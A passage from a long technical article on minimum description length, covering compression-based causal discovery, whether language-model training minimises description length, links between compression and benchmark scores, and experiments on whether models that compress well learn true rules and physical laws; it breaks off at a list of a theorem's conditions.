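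Dhir and colleagues measured how well each method ranked pairs by its confidence, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their method scored 78.3 on the Tübingen pairs, and the best other method they tested scored 76.6. Tran and colleagues later ran several methods on the same data and counted correct decisions. The table includes QCCD, which is also a compression method, and RESIT, which tests whether the noise is independent of the supposed cause.

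| Method | Additive noise | Complex simulated pairs | ChaLearn challenge pairs | Tübingen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMIC | 100% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| QCCD | 100% | 64% | 54% | 77% |
| SLOPE | 18% | 46% | 56% | 72% |
| Dhir and colleagues' method | 100% | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| RESIT | 100% | 77% | 73% | 62% |

SLOPE has the third-best result on the real pairs but is wrong on 82% of the simplest artificial ones. Random guessing would be wrong on only about half, so SLOPE's code systematically favours the wrong direction on such data. Its 72% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs is also ten percentage points lower than Marx and Vreeken reported, and the one extra pair in the newer test can hardly explain the difference.

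### Whole graphs

With more than two variables, a score can find some arrows from colliders and needs a further asymmetry only for the rest. *Discovering Fully Oriented Causal Networks* (Mian, Marx and Vreeken, 2021) extends the regression approach to whole graphs. For each variable, the method encodes the parents, a flexible curve that predicts the variable from them, and the remaining errors. The program, GLOBE, adds arrows one at a time, starting with those whose direction makes the most difference to the code length. Whenever a variable gains a parent, GLOBE checks whether reversing any of that variable's outgoing arrows would shorten the total code length. Finally, it removes unnecessary arrows.

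Mian and colleagues prove that the score finds the true graph up to Markov equivalence if their assumptions hold, there is enough data and the search is exhaustive. They can guarantee the direction of the remaining arrows only if the relationships are non-linear and have very little noise. There are too many graphs to check them all, so GLOBE searches step by step and may miss the best one.

In one test with ten unrelated variables and 1,000 data points, GLOBE found no false arrows in any of 100 data sets. Its four rivals found false arrows in 10% to 50% of the data sets. A harder test used graphs with every possible arrow and measured the share of variable pairs for which the inferred graph gave the wrong effect of an intervention. GLOBE got 28% of pairs wrong with 100 data points and still got 26% wrong with 2,000. RESIT got 40% wrong with 2,000 points. GGES, which leaves some arrows undirected,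 got 18% to 49% wrong, depending on how one directs them.

In 2021, Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues used the prequential code for the same task in *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks*. They train a network to predict each variable from its supposed parents, retraining it from scratch for each new block of data. Five variables can form over 29,000 possible graphs but only 80 combinations of a variable and its parents, so they can train the networks once per combination and add up the relevant results to score each graph.

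The early predictions are essential for detecting unnecessary arrows. Bornschein and colleagues illustrate this with a chain A → B → C in which each variable has five values. After 100 examples, a table that predicts A from both B and C does clearly worse than one that uses only B, because it has more probabilities to learn, even though C is unnecessary. After 1,000 examples the two tables do equally well, so comparing only the fully trained models would miss the difference. The prequential total includes the early loss, and it is more than 70 bits longer for graphs with every possible arrow than for the true graph.

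In this example, the three Markov equivalent graphs scored best, and their scores were nearly equal. With neural networks and a chain of sine functions with a little noise, the true graph scored about 700 bits better than the next best after 50,000 examples, so the score also identified the causal directions. Results on more varied data were weaker. On ten artificial data sets with five variables, the method found the right equivalence class in eight cases, compared with six for DAG-GNN, a rival neural method. With 20 more strongly non-linear systems, it succeeded in 12.

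Bornschein and colleagues also used 7,466 samples of human immune cells, with measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules. Some samples came from experiments in which biologists activated or inhibited a particular molecule. The inferred graph differed from the one biologists accept in 16 places, compared with 19 for DAG-GNN and 22 for another method, NOTEARS. The original study of these data found 20 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would differ from that study's graph in only 20 places. Many other graphs also scored well, and averaging over them raised the expected number of differences to 18.4.

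### Counting gradient steps

Another proposal is to measure how quickly a network trains. Neural networks learn through gradient steps, small changes to the weights that reduce the error. Bornschein and colleagues mention earlier work that infers causes from how fast a model adapts after the source of the data changes. They suggest that counting the examples a model needs may give a simpler justification than counting its gradient steps. A stronger claim, from February 2026, is that a network needs fewer gradient steps to learn to predict the effect from the cause than to predict the cause from the effect.

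The number of training steps depends on the units. Suppose a straight line predicts Y from X, both with mean zero. With squared error and a learning rate of η, a common update rule multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − η var(X) at each step. If η is 0.1 and X has a variance of 1, removing 99% of that error takes 44 steps. If Y has a variance of 4, the line that predicts X from Y needs only about nine. Measuring Y in different units could therefore change which direction trains faster, without changing which variable is the cause.

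Rescaling both variables to a variance of 1 solves this problem, but then the two lines train at the same speed, because the squared error depends only on the correlation between the variables. Any difference in speed must therefore come from the shape of the relationship or the design of the network.

Additive noise does not necessarily make the reverse network's task harder. The errors in the reverse direction usually depend on the input, but that does not necessarily make them larger. In the heater example, knowing whether the heater is on leaves 20% of the variance in temperature unexplained. Knowing the temperature leaves only about 7% of the variance in the heater's state unexplained, because temperatures on days with the heater on hardly overlap with those on days with it off.

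If training stops when 15% of the variance is unexplained, only the reverse network can reach that target. This would still be true if the heater's output varied slightly from day to day, making the cause continuous. Assuming additive noise and rescaled variables is therefore not enough to prove the claim. A proof would need further assumptions about the data, the network and the stopping rule, and those assumptions would have to hold for real pairs too.

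### Several environments

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) studies what happens when a learner compresses data from several environments together. Environments are settings, such as different countries or experiments, between which some of the mechanisms may differ. The learner can store a mechanism just once if it is the same in every environment, so compression favours the way of dividing the joint distribution into mechanisms that requires the fewest changes between environments.

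Suppose we have the altitudes and temperatures of cities in ten countries. The countries have different mixtures of high and low cities, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. If each distribution or mechanism takes 50 bits to describe, describing the data in the causal direction takes ten distributions of altitude and one mechanism, or 550 bits. The reverse direction takes ten distributions of temperature and ten mechanisms, or 1,000 bits, because the probability of each altitude at a given temperature also differs between countries. A program could instead calculate the reverse mechanisms from the causal mechanism, but it would then have to contain the causal mechanism.

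Each additional country adds 50 bits to the difference between the models' lengths. With 42 countries, the difference would be 2,050 bits, more than the change of programming language in the earlier example could reverse. More data from a single environment usually increase the difference only slightly.

Wendong and colleagues do not assume that the learner knows which mechanisms changed, or that the data are enough to identify the true causal graph. They therefore define "algorithmic causality" as a property of the program chosen to compress the data. This definition applies where the usual assumptions fail, but the arrows in that program are not guaranteed to predict the results of interventions correctly.

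Compression can favour a causal arrow that does not exist. Suppose that several weather stations record storms and barometer readings, but not air pressure, which affects both. Storms are equally common at every station, but some barometers get stuck on "low" more often than others. A program that describes storms first can store their frequency once and change only the rule that predicts readings from storms at each station. A program that describes readings first has to change both the frequency of low readings and the rule that predicts storms from readings. Compression therefore favours an arrow from storms to barometer readings, even though a storm produced without a change in air pressure would not move the needle.

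Wendong and colleagues also argue that two models can have the same cross-entropy even if only one of them reuses mechanisms. In the example with ten countries, one model might store the effect of altitude on temperature once, while another stores ten identical copies. Both models give every data set the same probability, so their cross-entropy is equal, but the second has a longer description. If data from an eleventh country arrived, the first model would only have to learn that country's mixture of altitudes, while the second might also have to relearn the effect of altitude on temperature.

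## Does training a language model minimise description length?

Standard training minimises only one of the two terms in a two-part code. If we add up the cross-entropy loss over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and express it in bits, we get L(D|M), the length of the text when encoded using the model. The loss has no term for L(M), the number of bits needed to describe the model, which for a large language model can be far greater than the length of the text. A prequential code needs far fewer bits for the same network, but training does not directly minimise the length of that code either.

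### The missing term

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes. With a two-part code, a sender would have to transmit all of this before any of the data.

If every weight takes 16 bits, L(M) is the same for every setting of the weights. Lowering the loss on the training data then lowers the total description length by the same amount, so in a narrow sense training does minimise the length of a two-part code. But this code doesn't give simple settings of the weights shorter descriptions than complicated ones. If a code did give simpler networks shorter codewords, L(M) would vary, but training wouldn't directly reduce it because it isn't part of the loss.

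Image classifiers can learn to reproduce labels assigned to the training images at random, which brings the loss close to zero even though random labels cannot be compressed. The information about the labels is then stored in the weights, which the loss doesn't measure. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, trained a small network on random labels with an objective that included the information in the weights. The total description length settled at what guessing would give, and the weights retained no information about the labels. With the true labels, the total was much lower, and the weights accounted for about half of it.

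The survey *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) argues instead that a model's complexity should not count towards the description length, however great it is, because in Shannon's formulation the sender and receiver agree on the model beforehand. This is reasonable for text written after the model was finished, but not for the training data. Those data determined the weights, so nobody could have agreed on the code beforehand. The claim that a learner approaches the shortest description is about the data it learned from, so the description length must include the model.

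### Two ways to pay for a network

One way to account for a language model's weights in the description length is to encode them directly, either at a fixed number of bits each or with the variational code that Tran and colleagues used for cause-effect pairs. The other is to use the prequential code, which sends no weights.

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes on two standard image sets: 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). The receiver has the images and needs the labels. There are ten possible labels, so each takes 3.32 bits without a model. The table gives totals in thousands of bits. The two-part figures cover only the weights, so the true totals would be higher.

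| Code | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, after shrinking the network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks achieved no compression under the two-part codes, but the prequential code took 0.07 bits per label for the digits. The variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimises exactly this code length and still produced descriptions two to five times as long as the prequential ones. The variational code also favoured small networks. The network with the shortest variational code classified fewer than 70% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93% for the network with the shortest prequential code.

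A variational code is as short as the corresponding Bayesian mixture code only if its distribution over the weights equals the true posterior. In practice, researchers use simple distributions that treat the weights as independent, and any mismatch with the posterior adds bits. A long variational code may therefore reflect a poor approximation rather than a complicated network. More generally, every practical code gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

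The prequential code has no separate part for the model, which makes it harder to say how complex the model is. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the message must contain the network's description, since the receiver ends up with the trained network. Yang and colleagues later proved a version of this for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. On average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short codewords to weights that training on the training images tends to produce. Nobody could use this code in practice, because constructing it would require knowing the true probabilities of the labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

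Large language models usually don't achieve a near-perfect fit to their training text, so this theorem does not cover them. But the prequential code suits them well if they train on each passage only once. The loss on a new batch, measured before the weights change, is exactly the prequential code length for that batch. The area under the loss curve is therefore a description length for the whole training set. The receiver also needs the training program and the random starting weights, but a short program can generate those weights.

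Suppose a model with 70 billion weights is trained on a trillion tokens in a single pass, and its average loss over the run is 0.1 bits per token above its final loss. That excess is 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. But developers generally judge a training run by its final loss rather than by the area under the loss curve. They count two runs that end at the same loss as equally good, even if one gives a longer description of the data because its loss fell more slowly.

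### A gigabyte of Wikipedia

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues calculated two-part description lengths for language models, counting two bytes for each weight. They compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Chinchilla is a family of models from Google DeepMind, Llama 2 is a family from Meta, and gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs.

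| Compressor | Text alone | Text and weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The largest model gives the shortest encoding of the text but by far the longest total once its weights are counted. The small Transformer, which Delétang and colleagues had trained on the first tenth of the file, has the shortest total. Ordinary compression of the weights hardly helps, since gzip and LZMA2 saved only about 10% on a network with 38 million weights.

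The ranking would change with enough text. The larger Chinchilla model saves 30 megabytes per gigabyte of text compared with the one-billion-weight version, but its weights take up 138 gigabytes more. At these rates, its total would be shorter only for more than about 4.6 terabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in small Transformers. The best model size grows with the amount of text, and beyond that size, extra weights take more bits than they save.

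The prequential code does much better on the same file. In October 2026 Tommy He of Tufa Labs described a program called *tufazip* (He, 2026), which compresses enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, about 10.5% of the original. That total includes the decoder and the starting weights. The program begins with a trained model of 34 million weights, stored in 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per weight. It copies two trained layers of that model into twelve layers, giving a network of 163 million weights. The twelve layers then learn independently as the program works through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the final weights, which would take 326 megabytes at 16 bits each, about three times *tufazip*'s total size.

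Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, compressed the text to about 83 megabytes, not counting the weights. The total for *tufazip*, with everything included, is only 22 megabytes larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Chinchilla, because Delétang and colleagues split the file into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each without the preceding text.

The program *tufazip* took second place on the *Large Text Compression Benchmark* when He submitted it in September. The benchmark ranks programs by the size of the compressed file plus the zipped decompressor. An earlier program based on a Transformer, nncp, led the list in May 2026 with 107,261,318 bytes. It took almost three days to compress the file and as long again to restore it, but running time affects neither the ranking nor description length.

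Even in *tufazip*, gradient descent lowers only the loss on the current text. Its developer reduced the total length by comparing designs on the first 100 million bytes and keeping those that looked best for the full file. Making training itself account for the model's description length would require changing the objective.

### Predictors and order-preserving compressors

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, but turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that this can be done for compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its codeword does too.

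Suppose a predictor's average loss on a complete text exceeds the entropy by δ bits. Arithmetic coding, which adds at most two bits, turns this predictor into an order-preserving compressor whose average code length exceeds the entropy by at most δ + 2 bits. Conversely, an order-preserving compressor with an average excess of δ bits yields a predictor whose excess loss is at most δ bits.

One can build a predictor from a compressor by feeding random bits to its decoder. A text whose codeword has L bits then comes out with a probability of at least 2^−L, so texts with short codewords are likely. Predicting the next token also requires the combined probability of all texts that share a given beginning. These texts are adjacent in dictionary order, so an order-preserving code assigns them one unbroken range of random bit strings. Two binary searches find the ends of the range, and its width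 gives the combined probability. Dividing the width for "the cat sat" by the width for "the cat" gives the probability that "sat" comes next.

Without the order, the conversion can fail. Mazor and colleagues prove this assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. Under this assumption, some kinds of data have a fast compressor that reaches the entropy exactly, while the excess loss of every fast predictor grows in proportion to the length of the text.

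For example, suppose each text is a million bits generated by a cipher from a 256-bit key, followed by the key. A compressor can read the whole text, store only those last 256 bits and regenerate the rest. A predictor must predict the million bits before it reaches the key, so unless it can break the cipher, it has to treat each bit as a coin toss. Training a model to predict the next token may therefore miss a very short description that appears only at the end of the text.

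The theorem does not count the length of the model. Mazor and colleagues define loss and code length for a predictor that sender and receiver already have, and require only that it run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time does not grow too steeply with the length of the text. Under this definition, a one-kilobyte program and a network with 140 gigabytes of weights yield equally good compressors if they have the same loss. The theorem makes "language modelling is compression" precise for L(D|M), the length of the data given the model, but it doesn't show that a good language model is a short description of anything.

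### Compression and benchmark scores

Models that compress new text better tend to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each area, they collected recent matching text, such as Python code for programming, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area. It was much weaker when the text did not match the subject of the test.

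Huang and colleagues concede that, strictly, the weights should count too, but they treat their size as negligible because it can be spread over a very large amount of text. Their own collections held about 330 million characters, while the weights of their 70-billion-weight models take up roughly 400 times as much space as that text. The correlation is therefore between test scores and the data term alone.

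Later work supports the association but finds that a curve describes it better than a straight line. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer programming models on several languages and on tasks such as explaining and repairing code. They first briefly trained each model to answer in the required format, so that formatting mistakes would not lower its score. A logarithmic curve fitted the results with a typical error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. On this curve, each equal saving in bits raises the score by the same percentage, so the best compressors gain the most points from a further saving. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies covered only a part of the curve that looks straight.

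Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models on text published in July 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. The rank correlation between compressed size on technical text and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was −0.88. They also found that model size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression across all their texts. A model with P billion weights reduces text to about

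3.200 P^(−0.290) + 5.328

per cent of its original size, not counting the weights. According to this curve, increasing P from 1 to 30 lowers the figure from 8.5% to 6.5%. The larger model is better on any amount of text if its weights are free. If each weight takes two bytes, the best size depends on the amount of text. For one terabyte, the shortest total comes from a model with about 3 billion weights, and for ten terabytes from one with about 20 billion. A ranking by compression without weights can thus differ greatly from a ranking by total description length.

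A model's size and the amount and quality of its training data could also be a common cause, improving both compression and test scores much as air pressure affects both barometer readings and storms. Some kinds of training break the link between compression and test scores. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their fit for mathematics because these models had probably been trained on questions from the tests and scored higher than their compression predicted. They also left out all models further trained to answer requests, since that training makes a model more useful but worse at compressing ordinary text.

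### Compression inside the network

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., ICLR 2026) describes training as compression in another sense. It examines how much information a network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from its input, keep about the input and about the text that follows. An ideal representation keeps only what helps to predict the following text. This is lossy compression, like that of an MP3 file, which drops sounds that listeners would hardly notice. The codes used in MDL, by contrast, must reproduce the data exactly.

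Conklin and colleagues studied OLMo 2, a family of models with published versions from throughout training. In the model with 7 billion weights, the representations first gained information about the following text. Once the loss began to level off, they slowly lost information about the input and moved closer to the ideal. The 32-billion model did the same, but the 1-billion model drifted away from the ideal after the first phase. Across 47 models from several developers, the ratio between the two kinds of information correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, but it did not predict how well models follow instructions.

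These measurements are approximate. Most relate each representation to single tokens, and the longest context Conklin and colleagues could handle was four tokens, although the models read up to 512. Their ratio also uses a simplified limit that may be unattainable for real text.

Compressing representations does not shorten the model. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, both before and after the representations lose information. Yang and colleagues prove that if a short code can describe the weights, then the way the network represents its inputs cannot depend very much on the particular training data. The converse is false, because a network that gives every input the same representation has discarded all information about the input, but its weights could still take up 140 gigabytes.

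### What test scores reveal about the process

The correlations are good evidence that much of what helps a model predict text also helps it answer exam questions. They show much less about whether the model has found the process that produced the text. Tan and colleagues compute the compression rate from next-token probabilities, and on a test such as MMLU they take the model's answer to be the letter it gives the highest probability. Two mechanisms that give the same probabilities would therefore get the same results on both measures.

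The answer keys also come from people, often from the same textbooks and exams that appear in the training text. If an error is common in such sources and the key repeats it, learning the error improves both compression and the score. A high score is better evidence of knowledge about the world when someone has checked the answers independently of the text, for instance by experiment. A test of causal knowledge would also need questions about interventions that the text does not describe and whose results differ from what the correlations in the text suggest.

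## Do models that compress well learn what is true?

A model that compresses text well learns what people write, including their mistakes. In controlled experiments, transformers moderately favoured correct solutions over unpredictable errors, but not over errors that followed one consistent rule. A model can also predict physical data almost perfectly without using the law that governs them. Some theorems show that an agent must have learned how its environment works, but they assume the agent already copes with interventions or can reach many different goals.

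### Text as a record of belief

What people write depends on the facts, but also on their beliefs, their sources and any wish to mislead. The shortest exact description of their text therefore has to include the errors too.

Suppose 1,000 texts answer the same question, and 700 of them repeat a popular mistake. A model that predicts the mistake with 70% probability encodes the answers in 881 bits, as with the biased coin. A model that always assigns the correct answer 99% probability needs about 4,655 bits.

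Learning the correct answer can still save bits. If specialists wrote the 300 correct texts and their style identifies them, a model can predict nearly all 1,000 answers by learning the fact, the mistake, and which writers tend to give each.

True statements also tend to appear together. Suppose a document makes ten claims, each with a true and a false version. If the writer picks each version by tossing a coin, the ten choices take 10 bits. If every document is either entirely true or entirely false, the first choice takes one bit and the rest take none, provided the model knows which versions belong together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that learns to separate true from false statements because this lowers its loss. But the saving is the same for both kinds of document, and a model that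 has learned the difference will continue a false document with more falsehoods.

### Correct and incorrect mathematics

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself favours correct statements. For the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, every incorrect solution contains a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

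To measure a model's preference for correct solutions, Krestnikov lists every false solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, then divides the probability the model gives the correct solution by the total probability it gives the correct and false solutions. Half the solutions in the training data are correct, so a model that only matches that frequency scores 50%.

A perfect compressor of these data would also score 50%. For a new problem from the same source, it would need one bit on average to encode whether the solution is correct. A model with a share of 59% would need about 1.024 bits. Any preference for the truth in this experiment therefore makes the description slightly longer, so the preference must come from the way the network learns.

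The first version of the study used a different measure, comparing the correct solution with a single false one. This measure automatically favours the truth when many errors are possible. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half evenly over eight errors, the correct solution is eight times as likely as any one error, even though correct and false solutions have equal total probability.

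The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. On the older measure, the correct solution ranked above a random error in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov got similar shares, 59.4% and 50.1%, from a second data set in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

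In the main experiment, smaller models scored far lower against random errors: 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million. These scores don't show that the models preferred errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% for correct solutions even though it had never seen an incorrect one, because it had not learned the mathematics well enough. The preference for correct solutions is therefore clear on both data sets only at 86 million parameters.

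Frequency matters a great deal when the errors are consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors have less influence. When each problem came with four randomly wrong solutions and one correct one, a model that matched these frequencies would have given the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

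### Longer false rules and predictable errors

If training favoured the set of rules with the shorter description, the correct solution should win more often when the false rules take longer to describe. The first version of the study reported this pattern, with the correct solution winning 47% of pairs against one false rule and 88% when errors came from a mixture of ten. The newer measure shows no such gain, as the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 38.7% with ten.

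Krestnikov also tried false rules that store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Making the false rule longer again gave the correct solution no advantage, although nobody has explained why its share was above 50% with the shortest rule. Krestnikov therefore withdraws the claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system. Krestnikov also drops two other claims from the first version: that the preference for truth exists at every model size, and that consistent errors push models below chance. The below-chance result turned out to reflect the shorter length of the false solutions.

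The result counts against a simple MDL explanation of why models prefer correct answers, but not against MDL as a method of choosing models. A code for the whole data set can include even a long false rule once and use it for thousands of problems. It still has to encode whether each solution is true or false, and giving true solutions a probability above one half would not make the code shorter.

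Predictability mattered more than length. In a further experiment, the false answer to a multiplication problem differs from the true one by an offset from a fixed list of ten. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determines the offset, so a model can learn the pattern. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability in larger models.

| Training data | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
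|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Errors chosen by a learnable pattern | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No errors | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn, the share rose to about 49% at 474 million parameters. When the pattern involved every number in the problem, the models never learned it, and the share was about 55%, as with random errors.

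At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still the most likely one, with about 43% of the probability. The false answer chosen by the pattern had about 23%, and the other false answers had the remaining third. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities, which are not enough to tell whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less sure of the right answer.

The study is also limited because it uses artificial errors and its largest models are small by current standards. Krestnikov trained most of the models above a billion parameters only twice per condition, for less than half a pass through the data. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design scored only 51.2% against random errors, so the preference may depend on the architecture. Nobody measured the description length of any trained model, so attributing the results to compression remains an interpretation.

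The most secure finding is that models don't favor the truth when errors are consistent. This also held for Wikipedia articles in which Krestnikov replaced names according to a fixed scheme: models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Outside such experiments, other evidence may contradict a false belief. When Krestnikov added checks to the problems that the false rules could not satisfy, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks. The 86-million-parameter model preferred it in 60.5% of pairs with the checks. Like exceptions to the rule that swans are white, the checks take extra bits to encode under a false rule, but a mistake that everyone repeats and nobody checks leaves no such exceptions in the text.

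### Orbits without gravity

Simulated numerical data avoid the problem of human error, since the simulation's law is the truth. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used such data to test whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind the data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

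The main test examines how the model learns something new from little data. Vafa and colleagues created 100 data sets of 100 examples each, with outputs that depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These are the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each data set. If the original model had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar physical states. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

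Vafa and colleagues next trained the model to predict gravitational force directly, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method with access to the true physical state, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

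The test is arguably unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit around a heavy sun reveals almost nothing about that mass. The extra training partly addressed this problem by including two true force values from every orbit in the test, since only the distance changes within an orbit. A separate model, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, also failed to recover the law.

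The same study includes a small test of three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the missing ones. Most results were poor. The models' training data certainly included textbook statements of Newton's law, so the test shows that they failed to apply it here. Much newer models have since replaced them.

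A similar gap appeared in the board game Othello. After training on lists of moves, the models chose legal next moves more than 99% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained them further on new tasks, the models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. One model often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right. Training on game records still helped, raising the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

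### Kepler and Newton

Newton's law may not give the shortest description of these orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, which Johannes Kepler's laws also describe. If the orbit's plane and the sun's mass are known, three numbers give the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and a fourth gives the planet's place on it. Newton's law also needs four numbers, two for the starting position and two for the velocity. The ellipse description needs one extra bit for the direction of travel. Otherwise, the two descriptions differ in length only by the difference between the short programs that turn these numbers into an orbit.

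In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the team asked whether models had already progressed from prediction to a model of the world, and left open whether they could. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a model could do this, at least in a simpler setting, if they changed how it received its data.

Liu and colleagues blame part of the earlier failure on the way the transformer represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model started training with no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not have calculated distances or forces.

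Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the model could use. To find out what the model had learned, they tried to calculate physical quantities from its internal activations with a linear formula. The table gives the fraction of variation that the formula explained.

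| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

When the model was given two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly, as a simulation based on Newton's law would. When it was given 100, it represented the ellipse and made better predictions, because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise, while two noisy points give a poor estimate of the velocity. Lower prediction error usually means a shorter encoding of the data, so the better compressor in this experiment relied less on forces. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian model by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

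A formula that recovers the force from the activations shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to make predictions. The researchers also had to know which quantities to look for.

The difference between the two kinds of model would matter most after an intervention. Suppose something suddenly increases the speed of a planet in a circular orbit by half. The planet now exceeds escape velocity and will leave the solar system. A model that computes forces from the latest position and velocity could predict this, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would predict that the planet comes back. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to handle such unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this. The Newtonian model has no advantage in description length when the training data contain no such interventions.

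### Agents that survive interventions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes the best possible decision after every intervention on its environment in a large class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all its probabilities.

In the weather example, suppose a harbour master must decide each day whether to close the harbour. Closing it means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving it open during a storm means a loss of 4, so closing is better whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%. As before, half of all days have low pressure, and storms come on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. The harbour master cannot see the weather, but knows exactly how an outsider will interfere with it.

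Suppose the outsider prevents any storm with probability r, and otherwise sets the air pressure to low. The chance of a storm is then 0.8(1 − r), which falls to 25% when r is 68.75%. A perfect harbour master will close the harbour when r is below 68.75% and open it when r is above. If we observe where the decision changes, we can calculate the probability of a storm at low pressure as 0.25/(1 − 0.6875) = 0.8.

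Now suppose the outsider pushes the barometer's needle to "low" instead of changing the pressure. The chance of a storm is 50% unless the outsider prevents it, so the harbour master should open the harbour once r reaches 50%. Someone who thought that low readings caused storms would put the chance at 74%, which is how often storms follow natural low readings, and would keep the harbour closed until r reached 66%. They would lose money whenever r was between 50% and 66%. To avoid such losses after every intervention, the harbour master must know which variables cause which.

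The theorem has several conditions:

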